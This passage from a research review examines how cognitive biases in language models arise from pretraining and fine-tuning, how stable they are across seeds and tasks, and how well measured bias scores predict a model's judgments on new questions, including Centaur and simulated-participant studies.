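Framing bias clearly varied with the base model, since every OLMo model scored higher than every T5 model. Loss aversion varied with the instruction data, and all six models tuned on Tulu-2 scored higher than all six tuned on Flan. Among 32 biases, one such split could arise by chance. Still, even if biases generally come from pretraining, a particular bias may not.

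The effects attributed to pretraining in this experiment could also reflect model size or internal design, because OLMo and T5 differ in both as well as in the text they learned from. The researchers partly addressed this by testing six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, two base models that are much more alike. Their biases also grouped by base model. All of these models are small and old by current standards, and larger models with longer post-training could behave differently.

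### Retraining with a different random seed

Biases also did not always persist when training was repeated with a different random seed. Three copies of OLMo, tuned on the same Tulu-2 data, scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 for status quo bias, where a negative score indicates a preference for change over the existing option. Their MMLU scores were nearly identical. Three runs of T5 tuned on Flan scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 for the endowment effect (valuing something more because one owns it).

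*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* describes this variability as moderate and only slightly greater than that of the MMLU scores. But in the OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2, it was nearly as large as the biases themselves. The standard deviation across seeds averaged 0.10, while the average size of a bias score was 0.11. Some biases were much steadier. The framing score, for example, was positive in all three copies, at 0.66, 0.32 and 0.60.

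Scores averaged over seeds partly matched those of the original released models. The correlations were 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so the averages accounted for about a quarter to a third of the variation. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.86 for status quo bias, but the three retrained copies averaged 0.19. Some of that gap probably comes from the reduced data and the less compute-intensive training method. Even so, a developer who retrained a model on unchanged data could release a version with a different status quo bias.

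### Looking for biases inside the model

If a bias had a recognisable form in a model's internal activity, researchers could look for the same form in other models. Huang and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They gave the models pairs of prompts and recorded the activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces from the text. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell which prompt of a pair had produced the activations.

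In Huang and colleagues' first design, one prompt contained a biasing cue and the other added an instruction to think carefully. The probes were more than 99 percent accurate, even at the earliest layer, where the model has hardly begun to process the text. The researchers concluded that the probes had only detected the instruction. They then rewrote the prompts so that both contained guidance in the same format. For example, one version said that similar past cases are often a reliable guide, and the other said that they are not.

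Accuracy still averaged 97.8 percent, which they take as evidence that models represent biases internally. But the two prompts still differed in wording, so a probe could learn to recognise advice against a mental shortcut without any information about how the model would answer. Accuracy was also nearly perfect across most layers for three of the four families of bias, much as in the first design.

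The directions the probes found did not transfer between models. Probes trained on one model classified the other's activations correctly 49.7 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Each model develops its own internal coordinates during training, so two models could behave identically and still need different probes. The failure to transfer therefore doesn't show that the two models have different biases.

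Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce the biases by steering, which means changing the activations while the model writes its answer:

*h*′ = *h* − *αv*

Here *h* is the original list of activations, *v* is the direction associated with a family of biases and *α* sets the strength of the change. Steering cut the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 percent, but learned directions reduced bias by only 1.6 percent more than random ones. A direction learned from one family also worked about as well on the others. Much of the reduction may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from removing a particular bias. Steering Qwen against judgment biases also lowered its scores on 25 other tests by an average of 19 percentage points.

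Researchers have also used causal tracing to study anchoring. This method copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which layers change the answer. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* reports that anchoring acts mainly in the early layers, and that reasoning reduced the effect more than any other remedy tested but did not remove it. The comparison across models is less convincing. Two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, showed clear anchoring on 22 and 25 percent of about 100 questions, compared with 27 percent for GPT-4o, which does not write out its reasoning first. These models differ in many other ways, and Kraishan found no reliable reduction in bias when the same models thought for longer.

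### An instruction to avoid bias

Huang and colleagues also tested a simpler intervention on three models, the third being GPT-4o-mini. They told the models to think carefully and rely only on objective facts. The average score rose from 17.7 to 24.3 percent on framing questions, but fell from 42.8 to 21.8 percent on questions about hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later.

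These percentages measure accuracy, not bias. An answer is accurate if it matches the one the model gave to the control prompt, which lacks the biasing cue. The instruction therefore improved the results on framing and worsened those on discounting.

The framing result is also weak. The gain of 6.6 points is only about two standard errors, given 100 pairs of prompts per bias and three models, and framing was among the five most improved of 30 biases. Chance could explain such a gain, but not the fall of 21 points on discounting.

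Even that fall may not mean that the models discounted future rewards more steeply. If the control answers came from prompts without the instruction, as the design suggests, a general change in how a model answers would also reduce the number of exact matches. Matching is also a poor standard on some of the 30 tests. In the loss aversion test, for example, a model with a steady preference has to give different answers to the two prompts.

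### Answering as someone else

An assigned role can change a model's answers without retraining, as Bose's personality prompts did. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) asked models to take the place of real people. Each of 1,648 participants talked with a chatbot and then made one of six decisions. Three tested framing and three tested status quo bias, including the road safety budget decision that earlier researchers had given to simulated respondents. The conversation consisted of either a few easy questions, for example about music, or a series of comparisons that required arithmetic and memory.

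The models then received each person's demographic details and conversation up to the decision, and had to answer as that person. The plainest of the three prompts told the model it was a participant in a research study. Another told it to answer as naturally as a person would in everyday life, and the third told it to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases.

A second paper, *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), covers only the 1,100 people who made the status quo decisions, and leaves out the 548 who made the framing decisions. Its preregistration, dataset and effect sizes for the 1,100 people and for GPT-4.1 are the same as in the larger paper, so it is not an independent replication.

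The study measured each effect with Cohen's *h*, which compares two shares of choices:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

Shares of 50 and 25 percent give an *h* of 0.52, and shares of 100 and 0 percent give the maximum, about 3.14. The table gives the results after the demanding conversation.

| Decision | People | GPT-4.1 as a participant | GPT-4.1 answering naturally | GPT-4.1 told to be biased |
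|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice framed as gains or losses | 0.73 | 2.45 | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| Distance in miles or minutes | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Travel choice with or without an environmental message | 0.57 | 1.98 | 1.82 | 0.74 |
| Road safety budget | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 2.78 |
| Inherited investment | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.76 |
| Current college job | 0.58 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.63 |

With the first two prompts, GPT-4.1 reproduced the four effects that were significant in people and did not show the two that were not. But several of its effects were far larger than people's. In the college question, almost every simulated person stayed in the current job, while only a modest majority of real people did so for one college and a minority for the other. After the easy conversation, GPT-4.1 also showed effects on all three framing questions, though none was significant in people. When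 told to be biased, it showed a strong effect even on the investment question, where people showed none.

When Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' words with random text, the accuracy of the models' predictions barely changed. The models apparently relied on what people in general tend to do and did not imitate individuals very closely.

For this reason, the results are poor evidence about a model's default judgment. When a model is asked what a biased person would choose, the correct answer is the biased choice. An economist who knows about status quo bias will predict that most employees stay in their current pension fund, but that prediction is not evidence of whether the economist would stay. Similarly, a model that fails to reproduce a human bias may only be bad at predicting people.

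Pilli and Nallur also gave the models the decisions alone, without a role, personal details or an earlier conversation. GPT-4.1 still made biased choices, which is better evidence of its default behavior. However, in this test every run of a given version of a question used the same prompt at a temperature of zero, so the model in effect gave one answer per version. The college question also does not separate status quo bias from a preference for the first option, because both status quo versions list the current job first. The three models that Huang and colleagues tested chose the first option in 78 percent of opinion questions, when chance would give 37 percent.

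### Where the biases come from

The data swap supports an origin in pretraining, but it does not show that models simply inherit biases from human writing, which is the most common explanation. OLMo and T5 both learned from text that people wrote, so simple inheritance should have pushed both in the human direction. Yet on belief bias with valid arguments, all six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones. The base model influenced the bias, but the cause could have been the choice of training text, the model's design or the way it learned.

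Preference training, the part of post-training based on human ratings, could also add biases, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. Itzhak and colleagues found stronger biases in models that had gone through instruction tuning, but some of those models had also gone through preference training. The data swap changed only the example answers used in instruction tuning. Huang and colleagues classify the preference for first-listed options as a product of preference training, but also suggest it could come from learning to predict text, and they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. A direct test would measure the same biases in one model immediately before and after preference training, using several random seeds.

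Kraishan suggests that post-training pushes models past neutrality toward an exaggerated rationality, which would explain reversed biases. The results from simulated participants offer limited support for this. When asked to answer as an ordinary research participant, GPT-5 reproduced none of the four significant status quo results that GPT-4.1 reproduced. GPT-5 may have learned to answer more rationally, but its bias was absent rather than reversed, and it may just have been worse at predicting people.

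Reversals can also appear without any attempt to make a model rational. Instruction tuning on ordinary conversations gave the original OLMo a reversed certainty effect, with a score of −0.13. Repeating the tuning with three random seeds gave scores of −0.15, −0.02 and +0.16. A reversal in a single released model may therefore be due to chance in its training run.

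## How well measured biases predict a model's judgment on new questions

People who read that a model is prone to anchoring usually want to know whether the bias will affect its answer to a question that the experiment did not include. A hospital, for example, may want to know whether a number in a patient's notes will shift the model's estimate of how long the patient will stay. Predicting one new answer is harder than estimating the average effect, because the average can be precise even when the effect varies widely between questions.

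### Where the differences between scores come from

A bias score for one model on one question combines several influences:

score = overall average + model + subject area + item + wording + combinations + chance

The item is the particular question within a subject area. Combinations are cases where one model responds unusually to one item, wording or subject. Chance is random variation between runs.

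*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging over more items, wordings and runs shrinks the error that each adds to the average. But the model, temperature and scoring method are fixed within an experiment, so a larger sample does not reduce their influence. Researchers have to repeat the experiment with other choices and report how much the result changes.

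Averaging over many questions can give a precise estimate of a model's average bias, but the bias on the next question could still be far from that average. Similarly, a student whose marks on 100 tests range from 50 to 90 and average 70 could still get 55 on the next test.

A model's own stable reaction to a particular question looks like chance unless the researcher repeats the question. *Machine individuality* (2026) separated the two by having every model rate every word in a set several times. On average, 16.9 percent of the variation came from a model's own stable reaction to particular words. The study did not cover judgment biases, but the same method would work for them.

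### From five questions to a sixth

Kraishan tested each bias on five management questions and published the average score and a test statistic, but no range for a new question. The published figures are enough to calculate one. It rests on two assumptions, that the new question comes from the same pool and that scores vary between questions in a roughly normal distribution. For anchoring, with an average of 0.163 and a test statistic of 5.02, the steps are:

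1. Divide the average by the test statistic to get its standard error: 0.163 / 5.02 = 0.0325.
2. Multiply by √5 to get the standard deviation between items: 0.0325 × √5 = 0.073.
3. Allow for the uncertainty in the average as well as the differences between items: 0.073 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.080.
4. Multiply by 2.776, the 95 percent value for five items: 2.776 × 0.080 = 0.22.

A new anchoring question should therefore score between about −0.06 and +0.38. The same steps give the last two columns of this table for all six biases.

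| Bias | Average score | Standard deviation between items | 95% range for a new item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | 0.073 | −0.06 to +0.38 |
| Framing | −0.336 | 0.099 | −0.64 to −0.03 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | 0.056 | −0.24 to +0.10 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | 0.131 | −0.54 to +0.26 |
| Availability | −0.035 | 0.046 | −0.17 to +0.10 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | 0.686 | −2.67 to +1.50 |

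Only the range for framing excludes zero, and its sign depends on the order of subtraction, which is unresolved. If the study did not adjust for that order, the range is +0.03 to +0.64. Anchoring was statistically significant on average, but there is about a 5 percent chance that a new question would show no anchoring or a reversal. For loss aversion, the range is wider than the scale itself, which runs from −1 to +1. Because the range includes impossible values, the assumption of a normal distribution fails there, and results from the five questions are almost no help in predicting the result for a sixth.

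These ranges are also too narrow for predicting a single model's score on a new question. Each item's score is an average over seven models, some of them at several thinking limits, and one model's score would usually vary more than that average.

Testing more questions would help less than one might expect. In the next table, the average and standard deviation for anchoring are assumed to stay the same as the number of questions grows.

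| Number of items | 95% interval for the average | 95% range for a new item |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.07 to +0.25 | −0.06 to +0.38 |
| 20 | +0.13 to +0.20 | +0.01 to +0.32 |
| 100 | +0.15 to +0.18 | +0.02 to +0.31 |

With 100 items, the average bias is known to within about 0.01, but the bias on a new item could still be anywhere from almost zero to nearly twice the average.

All five items were about management, so even the wider range does not apply to a question about medicine. Payne's framing scenarios give a rough idea of how much scores can vary between subjects. The same calculation for the six English scenarios gives a range of −1.76 to +2.38 for a seventh, on a scale from −2 to +2. Without the sports match, whose two versions described different situations, the range is still −1.09 to +1.16. Those results are not enough to predict even the direction of the framing effect in a new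 setting.

### Sixteen models and sixty scenarios

Few studies seem to have measured a bias on some questions and then tried to predict it on others. The nearest substitute is a study that gives many models the same questions and calculates how much of the variation each influence explains. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, did this for optimism, the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes. They asked 16 models for the probability of success in a scenario and, separately, for the probability of failure. The 60 scenarios covered six subject areas, with ten in each. The score is

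skew = probability of success − (100 − probability of failure)

If a model gives a student a 65 percent chance of passing an exam and a 45 percent chance of not passing, the second answer implies a 55 percent chance of passing, so the model scores 65 − 55 = +10. Fourteen of the models had positive average scores, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had negative ones.

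The average skew and its standard deviation between scenarios are enough to estimate a range for the skew in a new scenario, again assuming a roughly normal distribution. The table gives these ranges for five of the models.

| Model | Average skew | Standard deviation | 95% range for a new scenario | Chance of the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 | 11.9 | −7 to +41 | 9% |
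| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | 7.0 | −4 to +24 | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 | 11.7 | −18 to +30 | 30% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | +4.2 | 8.1 | −12 to +21 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 | 6.8 | −21 to +6 | 13% |

All five averages differ significantly from zero. An auditor could predict the direction of GPT-5.4's error on a similar question fairly well, but would get the direction of Claude Haiku 4.5's error wrong nearly a third of the time.

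Cho and Koshiyama attribute 35.3 percent of the variation in skew to the model, 24.2 percent to the scenario and 3.7 percent to the subject area, with 36.8 percent unexplained. They conclude that the bias is mainly a property of the model and that subject has a negligible effect. But knowing a model's average skew still leaves nearly two-thirds of the variation unaccounted for, and the 3.7 percent includes only shifts that all the models share. On questions about health habits, GPT-5.4-mini's skew rose from its average of +13.1 to +19.9, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from −7.7 to −10.2. Opposite shifts like these largely cancel in the subject's share and are counted as unexplained variation, so a subject could affect one model considerably and add little to that share.

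A model's bias changed little between languages. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, the standard deviation was 1.5 points between languages for the same model, compared with 7.2 points between models. In smaller checks, the direction of the bias also stayed the same when the prompt or temperature changed. But when a scenario stated the probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25 percent, every model repeated that figure and the skew was zero, so a new question that supplies the relevant probability should show no bias of this type.

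Labeling GPT-5.4-mini "optimistic" can lead to a wrong prediction. On average, the model put the probability of success at 57.3 percent and the probability of failure at 55.8 percent, so it seems to overestimate whichever outcome the question mentions. When asked about failure, it probably overestimates the chance of it, whereas the label would lead someone to expect an underestimate.

In a pilot with seven models and ten of the scenarios, the sign of the skew changed with the task for most models. All seven had a positive skew when they rated the significance of a plan's opportunities and risks, but six had a negative skew when they rated how strongly they recommended acting or not acting. Cho and Koshiyama advise measuring the bias separately for each type of task. Part of the reversal may come from the formula. The probabilities of success and failure must add up to 100, but a plan can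 have both large opportunities and large risks, so a model that rates both at 70 scores +40 without favouring either.

A score may also become useless when a developer changes a model's post-training. The post-trained version had a lower skew than the untuned version in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, but a higher skew in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. The untuned versions of the two larger Llama models gave a usable answer only about 60 percent of the time, so the exact differences for those two pairs are uncertain.

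### Comparing models across tasks

Another test of prediction is whether models keep the same order from one task to another. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) ranks six models by their attitude to risk in three tasks and compares the rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

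Six models form only 15 pairs, and two rankings would have to order at least 14 of them the same way for the agreement to be statistically significant at the usual level. A matching order is also weak evidence about any one model's answers. If every model became much more cautious in the second task, the ranking could stay the same while all the scores changed sign.

People do not behave very consistently across such tasks either. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) cites a large human study in which risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but tasks that required risky choices correlated only weakly with each other and with the questionnaires. The paper also reviews work in which models' descriptions of their own risk attitudes matched their choices weakly within a session and not across sessions. Asking a model whether it is cautious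 is therefore a poor way to predict its choices.

### How people generalise from a model's answers

Most users have no bias scores and judge a model by the few answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people do this. Its survey concerned correct and incorrect answers rather than judgment biases, but the problem of predicting one answer from another is the same.

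Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no revision, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs that seemed likely to produce one. They collected 18,972 examples in all.

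BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on the survey, could predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that did not, it ranked the first as more likely to do so about 81 percent of the time. It also predicted an average 46 percent chance that people would revise their estimates after a wrong answer, compared with 32 percent after a right one.

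But people's expectations of the models were often wrong. Participants who saw a correct answer about players swapping positions in a football match became more confident that the model would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but Llama 2 70B got it wrong. Seeing a correct calculation of an economic quantity also made them more confident that the model could do simple arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

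Vafa and colleagues compared these expectations with the answers of eight models. GPT-4 scored best if users relied on a model whenever they thought it more likely than not to be right. It scored worst if they required 99 percent confidence, which the researchers attribute to false confidence in larger models. But at 99 percent, GPT-4 scored only slightly below Alpaca 7B, a much smaller model (0.379 versus 0.392). The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, and for both models the expected chance of a correct answer on those questions was a little over 60 percent. The study is therefore stronger evidence of overconfidence about all eight models than of extra overconfidence about GPT-4.

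The comparison also used BERT's predictions of what people would believe after seeing one answer, but users usually see many. The models are several generations old, so their particular mistakes are mainly of historical interest.

### Predicting people with a model

Predicting a model's choices is a different problem from using a model to predict people's choices, as Pilli and Nallur did with simulated participants.

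Centaur is the best-known system for predicting human behavior. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Their tests are a good example of how to measure prediction on new material. They first tested Centaur on people it had not seen, then on a familiar task with a new story, a task with a new structure, and a task in a new subject.

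The table gives the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the choice the person made. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a probability of about 64 percent for a typical choice, and 0.58 to about 56 percent. Psychologists designed each specialised model for its particular task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
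|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur predicted people's responses better than Llama did in every test, but it may not have beaten a uniform guess on logical reasoning. The logical reasoning questions were based on the American law school admission test, which normally offers five options. If the experiment kept that format, a uniform guess would give each option a probability of 20 percent and score 1.61, which Centaur did not beat.

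*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* argues that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in people's earlier choices, such as a habit of repeating the last one. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested this on four tasks by replacing the instructions with a command to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the specialised models did, but less well than with the original instructions, so the instructions had some influence.

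A broader test had more favourable results. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data, then tested eight of them on 27 experiments with parts of the prompts removed or replaced. Without the instructions, the models kept 84 percent of their advantage over chance. When generic phrases such as "some points" replaced the details of what people saw and what happened after each choice, the models did worse than chance, so earlier choices alone were not enough for good predictions. However, the altered prompts were also unlike anything in training, which may itself have lowered the scores.

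Oh and Gobet also found that all 14 models predicted people better than the best model without the extra training on familiar experiments, but only three did on 18 new experiments. Centaur itself may transfer better. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that its extra training improved predictions on new tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

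A model can predict people's next choices well and still behave unrealistically over a whole experiment. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines whose payout rates swap halfway through. A program that repeats the person's last choice will be right on most turns, because people seldom switch. If the same program plays alone, it will keep choosing the same machine even after the other starts paying more. When Centaur played alone, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. In another slot machine task, Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur performed and explored much as people do, but Namazova and colleagues did not find the human pattern there either.

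Other critics accept the predictions but dispute what they mean. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) compares Centaur's task to finishing a story about someone in an experiment rather than taking part in one. A researcher who only wants predictions can ignore this dispute, but still has to decide how far to trust them on new tasks. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found Centaur's simulations useful on a task close to its training data, and recommends turning to human participants as tasks get further from that data.

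Human results are also becoming a less reliable guide to what an assistant will do. In the 2026 study, Binz and colleagues used a larger collection of experiments to compare models before and after post-training. Post-training made the models worse at predicting human choices in almost every comparison, with the largest gap on reasoning and language tasks. The gap for Qwen models trained to follow instructions grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. These effects are small, and predicting a person's choice is a different task from making a choice. Still, the results give no reason to expect a newer assistant to share a bias just because people have it.

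### A study that could test prediction

In a direct test, researchers would measure a model's bias on one set of questions, publish predictions for a second set, and only then run the second set. They need many items from a field to predict the model's bias on new questions in that field, and many fields to predict its bias in a new field, because a few examples are weak evidence about the next one. With room for 120 items, 20 fields with six items each would be better for predicting bias in a new field than six fields with 20 items each.

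Every model should answer every item in every wording. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes changes that leave the task largely the same, such as option order or phrasing, from larger ones, such as the size of the payoff, who receives it and how realistic the story is. Testing every model with both types of change would show whether a model reacts unusually to one field or only to one phrasing. With five wordings, two versions of each question, eight models and two runs, 120 items would take 19,200 calls per bias. Two runs are enough to estimate random variation, so any extra money is better spent on more items than on more runs.

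The items also need varied structures. Lin gives the example of a moral reasoning study that uses only trolley problems and so covers a narrow part of the subject. A loss aversion test that fills one template with 120 stories has the same weakness. Several people should write templates independently, and half of the items should use invented content so that researchers can check whether predictions from familiar questions hold on disguised ones. Researchers should also report refusals separately and test the scoring program on made-up answers that lean in a known direction.

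Before running the second set, the researchers should register a predicted score and a 95 percent range for each model and item. They can then compare the errors with those of a simpler forecast:

skill = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors / sum of squared errors of the simpler forecast)

A skill of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means no improvement over the simpler forecast. If the simpler forecast is zero bias, beating it shows only that models in general have the bias. To show that a particular model's past scores are informative, the predictions must beat a forecast based on the average score of all the models in the first set. About 95 percent of the new scores should also fall inside the registered ranges, and the ranges must be narrow enough to be useful, since a range from −1 to +1 would always be correct.

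The researchers should calculate predictive skill separately for new wordings, new items and new fields. If it were high for new items but near zero for new fields, an auditor could use a model's scores on management questions to predict its answers to other management questions, but would have to test the model on medical questions before a hospital relied on it.
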